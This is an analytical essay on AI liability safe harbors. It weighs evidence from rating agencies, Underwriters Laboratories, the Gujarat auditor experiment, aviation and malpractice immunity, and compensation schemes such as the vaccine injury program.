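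Becker and Milbourn themselves cite two cases in which competition seems to have helped. Ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P began competing with the established agency, A.M. Best. Competition also improved the work of stock analysts, who are paid indirectly by the investors who use their forecasts rather than by the companies they study. Analysts also make short-term predictions, so their mistakes become obvious much sooner than a bond rater's.

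Judging from these studies, a race to the bottom is a real danger but far from certain. The danger is greatest when the certifier is paid by the firm it assesses and mistakes take years to discover. AI certification would usually meet the first condition. It would meet the second for rare catastrophes, but much less so for safeguards that the public can test. If thousands of users can defeat a certified model's safeguards in its first week, the certifier's customers and critics will soon know.

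### The rating agencies' protection from lawsuits

For most of this period, the rating agencies had little to fear from lawsuits. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rating the Raters* recounts that they kept the energy company Enron at investment grade until four days before it went bankrupt in December 2001, then defended their ratings as "opinions" protected by the First Amendment. Accountants and other experts who let a company quote their work when it registers securities for sale can be liable if that work is misleading, but a federal rule exempted the recognized rating agencies.

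Congress repealed that exemption in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings in registration documents. Federal rules required those documents to disclose the ratings of many asset-backed securities, so the refusal threatened to halt new public sales of them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) promptly allowed issuers to leave the ratings out, so the new liability hardly took effect.

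Other parts of the Dodd-Frank Act made it easier to sue rating agencies for misconduct and increased the penalties they faced. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the act passed. The agencies gave lower ratings afterward and issued more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. Fear of lawsuits and regulators seems to have made the agencies more cautious without making them more accurate.

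This complicates an obvious remedy for AI safe harbors, which is to shield the developer but let victims sue a careless certifier. Certifiers might refuse to work on those terms, or might fail safe models to protect themselves. But if victims can sue neither the developer nor the certifier, nobody pays damages for a bad certificate. Nine months after Dodd-Frank became law, Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the act had also done little to change the system in which issuers pay their raters, which gives raters a conflict of interest.

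### Underwriters Laboratories

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is a more encouraging precedent. It began testing electrical products in 1894 with money from fire insurers, who had good reason to want strict tests because they paid when faulty wiring burned down a building. By 2016 it employed 13,000 people and ran nearly 100,000 product investigations a year, according to its own history (UL 2019).

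Manufacturers pay UL much as issuers pay rating agencies, so client payment cannot fully explain the agencies' failures. One difference is that insurers and retailers rely on the UL mark and may lose money if it is worthless and the product catches fire. FindLaw's *Suing Underwriters Laboratories in a Products Liability case* reports that some states and towns ban the sale of electrical goods without UL's approval, and that elsewhere distributors and retailers insist on its logo. The federal government also reviews UL's status. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration recognized it as a testing laboratory for five years from 1988, after which UL had to apply for renewal (OSHA 1995).

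Most importantly for the safe harbor debate, a UL mark does not make a manufacturer immune from liability. Rauchwerger and Errera (2006) explain in *Underwriters Laboratories* that courts have admitted compliance with UL standards as evidence that a product was state of the art, but that the mark does not settle whether the product was safe. A Texas lawsuit over an LG air conditioner ended in a $34 million verdict in 2004. LG had taken part in a UL program that lets manufacturers build certification into their own design and production under UL's supervision. The plaintiff's lawyer said that LG never produced the certification tests, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *UL Self-Certification Program Raises Safety Questions*.

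The UL mark can protect a manufacturer from claims that its label is false. Salvatore Badalamenti, a New Jersey homeowner, bought an alarm system labeled "UL Listed" and later sued its makers for misrepresentation. According to SDM, a security industry magazine, the federal court ruled that even if UL had made the wrong decision, the manufacturer had not lied merely by reporting it. This protection is much narrower than immunity for injuries.

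Courts have also allowed people to sue UL itself. An organization that takes on a service to protect others can be liable if it performs the service carelessly. Steel (1967), in *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation*, applied this principle in refusing to dismiss, before trial, a man's claim against UL over a fire extinguisher it had approved. UL won a later case in California, where the family of Raymond Dekens argued that by certifying small appliances as safe, UL had undertaken to protect him from the asbestos he encountered while repairing them. The appeal court disagreed (Fybel (2003), in *Dekens v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc*). A victim who sues UL therefore has to show that it took responsibility for the danger in question. Neither ruling ordered UL to pay damages.

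UL is good evidence that private certification can last for more than a century while manufacturers remain liable. It therefore favors the law California enacted in 2026, which treats an audit as evidence, over the safe harbor in the bill's first version. It also casts doubt on the claim that firms need immunity to motivate them to seek certification. However, UL's success depended heavily on insurers, retailers and local rules that required its mark, and AI certifiers do not yet have comparable support. AI systems are also harder to certify as safe than toasters, which have few uses and do not change after they leave the factory.

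### The Gujarat experiment

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives the clearest evidence on how to make certifiers more honest. Since 1996, heavily polluting factories there had been required to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change that arrangement for about half of 473 factories, selected at random. The changes lasted two years:

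- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so it could not choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

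Auditors in the unchanged system often reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories violated the limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did, according to Duflo and colleagues' summary of the research. Factories in that group paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the estimated cost of doing one properly. Some auditors were probably inventing measurements.

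Across all pollutants, 29% of the old-style audits falsely showed a factory complying. The reforms made such false reports 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found the same improvement within these firms. This suggests that the reforms changed how auditors behaved, rather than simply attracting more honest ones. The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

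The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. The changes probably depended on each other. Even with re-checks, auditors would have benefited from a reputation for leniency if factories could still choose them. Without re-checks, a better-paid auditor could have kept the extra money without doing better work, or taken a bribe.

Something similar could work for AI. A government could assign certifiers at random, pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to, and have a second team repeat some of the tests on the same version of a model. But random assignment would need several competent certifiers, and there may be only a few. It would also be harder for a second team to verify how a company handled a safety warning six months earlier than to repeat a test of a model's behavior.

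Another difference is that audits were compulsory in Gujarat, and the regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity. An AI developer in a voluntary safe harbor can leave if its assigned certifier is too strict.

### Licensed competition and the power to revoke

Defenders of private certification want to keep competition but have the government supervise it. The main source of the idea is *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their design, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must choose a licensed regulator but can switch. Competition is supposed to produce cheaper and more inventive oversight methods, such as automated monitoring, and licensing is supposed to prevent regulators from competing by tolerating more harm.

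Ball adopts the licensed market but makes joining it voluntary. To keep certifiers independent, Ball suggests requiring their staff to sell any financial stakes in AI companies, limiting the share of staff who come from the industry, and barring people who recently worked in it from certifiers' boards. Over time, lawmakers could also judge certifiers by results, such as the number of incidents their clients' models cause.

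Ball's main defense against a race to the bottom is a rule that if a certifier loses its license, all its clients lose their protection. This gives careful developers a reason to avoid certifiers with careless clients. Ball calls the rule a blunt instrument and intends it to be blunt so that it is used only for serious misconduct.

The threat of revocation becomes less believable as a certifier gains clients. A government could revoke a small certifier's license without much disruption. But if most of the leading developers used the same certifier, revocation would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits because of one company's failure. Officials would be reluctant to revoke that license, and developers would know it. A developer's safest choice might then be the certifier with the most large clients, even if that certifier is lax.

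Gujarat's old system already had a version of Ball's rule. The regulator could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports and void their reports for other factories, yet false reports were common. Duflo and colleagues note that the regulator barely reviewed the audits because it thought they were so unreliable. With so little review, the penalties did little to deter false reports.

American regulators have tended to avoid severe penalties for large certifiers. None of the three largest rating agencies lost its federal recognition after the 2008 crisis. When the SEC punished S&P in 2015 over its ratings of commercial mortgage securities, it barred the agency from rating only one type of them, for one year. The main exception is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which stopped auditing public companies in 2002 after its conviction over the destruction of Enron documents. That left only four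 large audit firms. Three years later, federal prosecutors settled with one of the four, KPMG, over fraudulent tax shelters instead of taking it to trial. Many observers thought the fear of losing another large auditor influenced the prosecutors.

Smaller penalties would therefore be more credible. The government could fine a certifier, stop it from taking new clients, or cancel only the certificates that depended on bad work. If it revoked a certifier's license, it could give careful clients a few months to find another. This grace period would make officials more willing to act, but it would also give clients less reason to avoid a lax certifier.

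### Paying certifiers to find problems

Rewards for certifiers can also go wrong. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models Hadfield and Clark's market using evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators gradually adopt whichever strategies earn the highest payoffs. Companies choose whether to act safely, and private regulators choose how much to invest in detecting unsafe behavior.

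In the model, paying regulators a bounty each time they catch a company behaving unsafely often fails. Companies adjust to how closely regulators are watching, and a regulator that deters all unsafe behavior earns no bounties, so it has little reason to keep investing in better detection. Bova, Di Stefano and Han recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the payment if the government discovers that they missed unsafe behavior they should have caught.

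This result is theoretical and depends on the government discovering at least some of what regulators miss. The engineers in Gujarat did this by repeating readings. An AI agency would need its own experts to repeat some evaluations, which reduces one advantage of private certification, that the government needs less expertise.

### Auditor independence in AI

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) draw on several of these precedents in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their coauthors include Ball and Weil, who disagree about safe harbors, and an employee of UL Solutions, UL's commercial arm, though coauthors did not have to endorse every claim. They recommend standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also call for urgent work on payment models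 that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

To supervise the auditors, the paper proposes a nonprofit body modeled on the one that has overseen American corporate auditors since the Enron scandal. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation or hold auditors accountable in other ways. The paper also recommends "targeted safe harbors", but these would protect good-faith safety researchers and auditors. It says this protection should not create a liability gap.

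Even independent auditors may not see enough to verify a company's claims. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, according to how much an auditor can verify without relying on the company's word. The best audits in early 2026 reached the first level. Only the fourth would rule out significant deception by the company, and neither the third nor the fourth was yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. A court that treats an audit as evidence can consider how much the auditor saw and what has changed since, but those questions don't affect the outcome if the law makes the certificate a complete defense.

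## What happened when other industries were given immunity

In theory, immunity should reduce care most where lawsuits had been effective at encouraging it. American governments have removed or limited liability in several industries, so researchers can test this prediction against accident and hospital records. The best-known studies have mixed results. Small aircraft had fewer accidents after liability was limited, and military patients who could not sue did about as well as those who could. But avoidable injuries rose in hospitals in states that capped malpractice damages.

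### Small aircraft after 1994

Annual sales of general aviation aircraft, meaning planes outside the airlines and the military, fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Manufacturers blamed lawsuits. They could be sued over any plane they had ever built, and many from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most product liability claims against manufacturers over planes with fewer than 20 seats once those planes were 18 years old.

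Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit to measure the law's effect. They compared planes over 18 with younger planes, before and after 1994, and also followed planes that turned 18 in the years after the law passed. In both tests, a plane's yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11% when its owner lost the right to sue. The effect disappeared when they repeated the first test with an imaginary law passed in 1987. Tabarrok later wrote in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), that the published version of the study put the reduction at 13.6%.

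The likely reason is that owners who could not sue had more to lose from a crash. They retired old planes sooner and flew less at night. Crash records over-represent careless pilots, so Helland and Tabarrok looked separately at crashes that investigators blamed on weather alone. In those crashes, pilots without a right to sue were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had the plane inspected within the past year.

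Helland and Tabarrok's study provides good evidence that users can become more careful when they lose the right to sue, but almost no evidence about how manufacturers respond. The manufacturers had designed and sold the planes in the study at least 18 years earlier, when they still expected to be liable. Helland and Tabarrok chose this setting because it isolates the users' response. AI developers, by contrast, keep changing their models and safeguards after release, and a safe harbor would apply while they make those decisions.

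The result is also limited because only minor accidents clearly fell, and they made up 12% of the total. The estimates implied that minor accidents had almost vanished, an effect that Helland and Tabarrok themselves thought was too large. They also warned that consumers in other industries might not respond the same way, because aviation is heavily regulated and pilots have a lot of safety information.

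Pilots' associations had lobbied for the law because they worried that manufacturers were leaving the business. The law still let people who were not on board, such as someone whose house a plane hit, sue the manufacturer. In cases of misuse, Ball's safe harbor would instead block claims from outsiders, who did not choose the product and can do little to make it safer.

Defenders of immunity make a second argument from aviation, that liability can make safer products too expensive. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) attribute a 90% fall in sales of new planes to a steep rise in manufacturers' liability costs. They estimate that the resulting aging of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Lawsuits probably don't explain the whole fall in sales, since a deep recession hit the industry in the same period. But the mechanism is plausible,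 and it would apply to AI if fear of lawsuits kept people using older models with weaker safeguards.

Rubin and Shepherd studied the same mechanism across many products and found in 2007 that state limits on tort liability between 1981 and 2000 were associated with about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, not counting road accidents. Caps on damages for pain and suffering were among the reforms associated with fewer deaths, but a reform that reduces awards when victims have other insurance was associated with more. These associations between state laws and death rates do not show whether any particular manufacturer became more or less careful.

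### Patients who cannot sue military hospitals

*Captive to Negligence* (Boerger, 2023) explains that a 1950 Supreme Court decision bars active-duty service members from suing the federal government for negligence connected with their service. The rule covers malpractice in military hospitals. Family members treated in the same hospitals can sue, and so can service members treated at civilian hospitals.

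Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied how doctors behave when a patient cannot sue. They compared service members treated on base, who cannot sue, with those treated off base, who can. They used patients who could sue in either place to account for other differences between the two kinds of hospital. They also studied service members who gained the right to sue when their base hospitals closed and they moved to civilian care. In both analyses, spending on hospital care was about 5% lower for patients who could not sue.

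The difference was largest in diagnosis. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), an NBER summary of the research, reports that these patients had 22% less testing. The study covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013 and found no evidence of more deaths or readmissions. Doctors seem to have ordered some tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

That supports the defenders' claim that liability can produce wasteful precautions. But military doctors are more likely than others to earn a salary, which gives them less financial reason to order tests, and active-duty patients are unusually healthy. Military and civilian hospitals also differ in ways unrelated to lawsuits. *Public and Private Options in Practice* (Frakes, Gruber and Justicz, 2023) found notably better childbirth outcomes off base than on base. The comparison with family members removes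 such differences only if they affect both groups equally.

The study also could not show what would happen if a whole hospital became immune from lawsuits. A military hospital treats patients who can sue alongside patients who cannot, so it still has a legal reason to control infections and train its staff. The study could detect only changes in the care that doctors adjust for each patient. This limit matters more for AI because a safe harbor for an AI model would usually cover everyone the model harmed.

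### Caps on malpractice damages

In *The deterrent effect of tort law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) studied Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which capped malpractice damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. They compared hospital records from these five states with records from 26 states that did not adopt caps in those years. They measured safety with 22 indicators of avoidable harm developed for a federal health agency.

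Needleman (2022), in *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses*, reports that avoidable injuries rose by about 16% after five states capped malpractice damages, while malpractice payments per doctor fell by 31%. Deaths did not clearly rise. The legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed an earlier draft for Jotwell in 2015, noted that safety worsened gradually, which might explain why studies of the first year or two after a cap had missed the effect. She also pointed out that the injury data come from billing records and miss some injuries. Zabinski and Black conceded that some other change in the five states might have caused the increase.

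Most other studies have not found that caps harm patients. In *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, a review of more than 100 pieces of evidence, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) conclude that caps generally reduce the use of health care without worsening outcomes. For care outside childbirth, they list two studies that found worse results on some measure, including Zabinski and Black's, three that found better results, and several that found no clear change.

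Needleman objects that many of these studies were too small to detect a change in rare events, and that nearly all their estimates pointed toward worse care when liability fell. Courtemanche and Garuccio agree that a finding of no effect can simply mean the data were too noisy. Needleman was arguing for a higher cap in California, and a hospital association funded Courtemanche and Garuccio's review. Zabinski and Black's study is larger and better designed than many of the others, but its results depend on five states. They make a modest rise in nonfatal errors plausible but not certain.

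In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2016) studied the effects of damages separately from those of the standard of care that doctors must meet. Quality seemed to improve when states began to expect better care from doctors. It did not measurably decline when states capped damages, or when they changed the standard in ways that arguably tolerated worse care. This suggests that raising a legal standard can improve practice even if damages stay the same, which is encouraging for safe harbors with demanding standards. However, the doctors in the study could still be sued if they fell short of the standard.

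### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who controls the risk. Pilots and owners control a large part of the risk of flying, so their extra care could reduce accidents even if manufacturers did nothing. Patients under anesthesia can do little to prevent a mistake. AI falls between the two, because a lawyer can check a chatbot's citations before filing them in court, but someone whose bank account is emptied by a stranger using an AI model has no chance to check what the model produces.

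The industries studied also faced very different levels of liability before the reforms. Small-plane makers faced up to 900 lawsuits a year in the early 1980s. In medicine, Engstrom notes, only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, and a doctor's insurance premium usually doesn't depend on the doctor's own record. If careless doctors rarely paid much before damages were capped, a cap could remove little deterrence. That makes Zabinski and Black's result surprising, and it may be why many other studies found no effect. Nobody yet knows how well lawsuits will deter careless AI developers, because courts have decided so few AI cases.

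These industries remained subject to other controls after they gained immunity. Federal inspectors still certified aircraft, and doctors could still lose their licenses and had a professional duty to their patients. Under the malpractice caps, patients could still sue for lost income and medical costs. AI developers have reputations to protect and face new state disclosure laws, but they are not subject to a licensing system like the one for doctors or aircraft. The finding that immunity did little harm in a tightly regulated field is therefore weak support for granting it to AI developers, who are lightly regulated.

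### Immunity earned by compliance

Unlike most AI proposals, none of those laws required anyone to meet a safety standard to earn protection. The protections for drugs, medical devices and cybersecurity are closer matches, but there is much less evidence about how they affected safety.

Michigan enacted an unusually broad defense for drug companies in 1995. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a drug and its label, and the company had complied with that approval, injured patients could not recover damages from the company. The exceptions were for bribery and for withholding or misrepresenting information that would have changed the FDA's decision. But in 2004, a federal appeals court ruled that patients could not use the fraud exception unless the FDA itself had found fraud, so the exception depended on the agency choosing to investigate.

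The same year, the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Merck later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle patients' claims, but Michigan's law kept its residents from sharing in the settlement. The state repealed the defense in 2023.

Michigan's law cost injured people money, but its effect on drug safety would be very hard to detect. Companies test and label a drug for the whole country, and Michigan has only about 3% of the population, so a company immune there still had nearly all its usual reasons to be careful. For the same reason, an AI safe harbor in one state would weaken incentives less than a federal one, as long as victims elsewhere could sue under their own states' laws.

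Makers of some medical devices have partial immunity nationwide. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery during heart treatment, the Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of the device blocked most claims under state law. Patients can still sue if a manufacturer violated federal requirements. The protection applies to devices that pass the FDA's most demanding review, on which the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours per application. Patients can generally sue over devices that qualify for a lighter review, which took about 20 hours.

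This arrangement gives more protection to devices that the government reviews more thoroughly, so it is harder to use as a precedent for protection based on a private certificate or published documents. Researchers could test the effect of immunity by comparing injuries from the two groups of devices before and after 2008. But injury reports are incomplete, and the groups differ in more than their exposure to lawsuits. A change in reports might also reflect doctors' choices about which devices to use.

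Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity law is even closer to the AI proposals, because it relies on standards rather than a regulator's approval. A company sued over a data breach has an affirmative defense if it had a written security program that reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. When a framework changes, the company must conform to the new version within a year, which reduces the risk of locking in outdated practices. The company has to prove in court that its program met the standard, because no certificate establishes this in advance.

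Other states have copied the idea but given companies weaker protection. Connecticut's 2021 law, for example, removes only punitive damages, so victims can still recover their losses. In 2024 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a broader bill, arguing that it would encourage companies to do the minimum to protect people's data. The California committee made the same objection to SB 813.

There is little evidence on whether these laws have changed the number of breaches. Companies do business in many states, so one state's law may affect them only slightly, and undiscovered breaches never enter the records. Data breach victims also often struggle to prove that a breach harmed them, so a defense against their lawsuits probably does little to strengthen or weaken companies' incentives to protect data.

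In EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* (November 2026), the privacy group's director, Alan Butler, opposes a Senate bill that would limit technology firms' liability and states' power to enforce the law against them. He argues that the timing is dangerous because AI systems are uncovering security flaws at an alarming rate.

### What happens to injured people

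Even if immunity had no effect on safety, someone would still have to pay for the injuries. A substitute for lawsuits can provide little compensation, as the military's has. Congress eventually let service members, who are barred from suing over military malpractice, file claims with the military itself. The military received 597 claims from 2020 to 2024 and approved 20, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Feres Doctrine*. The foundation opposes the ban on lawsuits, and the figures don't show how many of the rejected claims were valid. Injured service members may also qualify for disability benefits and continuing medical care, which most victims of an AI accident could not count on.

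The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 1986, replaces lawsuits more completely. Lawmakers feared that lawsuits would drive manufacturers out of the market and cause shortages, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). People injured by a covered vaccine petition a federal court, where specialized judges handle the case. They do not have to prove that anyone did wrong, according to American Action Forum's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*. *No-fault vaccine insurance* reports that vaccine supply and childhood immunization rates improved in the program's early years.

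The federal vaccine injury compensation program gets its money from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. The rate is the same for every manufacturer, so a company with a poor safety record pays no more per dose than one with a good record. The program therefore compensates people without giving manufacturers much reason to be careful, and leaves vaccine safety mostly to the FDA.

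The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 keeps nuclear plant operators liable for accidents but limits the total they can owe. Each operator must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. This gives each operator a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. In a sufficiently serious accident, operators also give up many of their usual defenses, so victims would not have to prove negligence.

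The limit could still leave many people unpaid. Compensation after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has cost several times $16 billion. Under the act, Congress would decide what to do about any costs above the limit, but the act provides no money to cover them.

### Ball's comparison and the missing fund

According to Ball, about 50% of the money in lawsuits reaches victims, compared with 85% under the vaccine program. These figures come from *The Economics of U.S. Tort Liability* (Beider and Elliott, 2003), a study for the Congressional Budget Office. The study cites a consulting firm's estimate that victims who file claims receive 46 cents of each dollar spent directly on the tort system. It puts the vaccine program's administrative and legal costs at 15%.

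The tort figure is a share of all spending on the system, including defendants' lawyers and insurers' expenses, rather than of the money awarded. Suppose a victim wins $100,000 and pays a third of it to a lawyer, while the defendant and its insurer spend another $45,000 on the case. The victim keeps about 67% of the award but only 46% of the total spending. Lawsuits are still so expensive that any justification for the tort system must rest on deterrence or fairness, as Beider and Elliott conclude.

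They also warn that a similar program for other injuries would probably cost more to run than the vaccine program, partly because it would have to establish who was responsible. Establishing responsibility would be a serious problem for AI. The vaccine program has an official table of injuries, and it presumes that a vaccine caused a listed injury if the injury appears within a certain time after vaccination. Such a table would be hard to write for AI-assisted fraud, where it may be unclear which model the criminal used or whether a model made any difference.

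The main AI safe harbor proposals did not copy the vaccine program's compensation fund. Neither the first version of SB 813 nor the RISE Act created a fund for people whose claims it would block. Ball's summary of the private governance plan mentions no fund either.

The proposals differ in how likely victims are to get compensation from someone else. Under the RISE Act, a patient harmed by an AI error could still sue a careless doctor, who probably has malpractice insurance. Under Ball's plan, a fraud victim could sue the criminal, who may be impossible to find. Under the first version of SB 813, the family in the committee's self-driving car example might have had nobody to sue.
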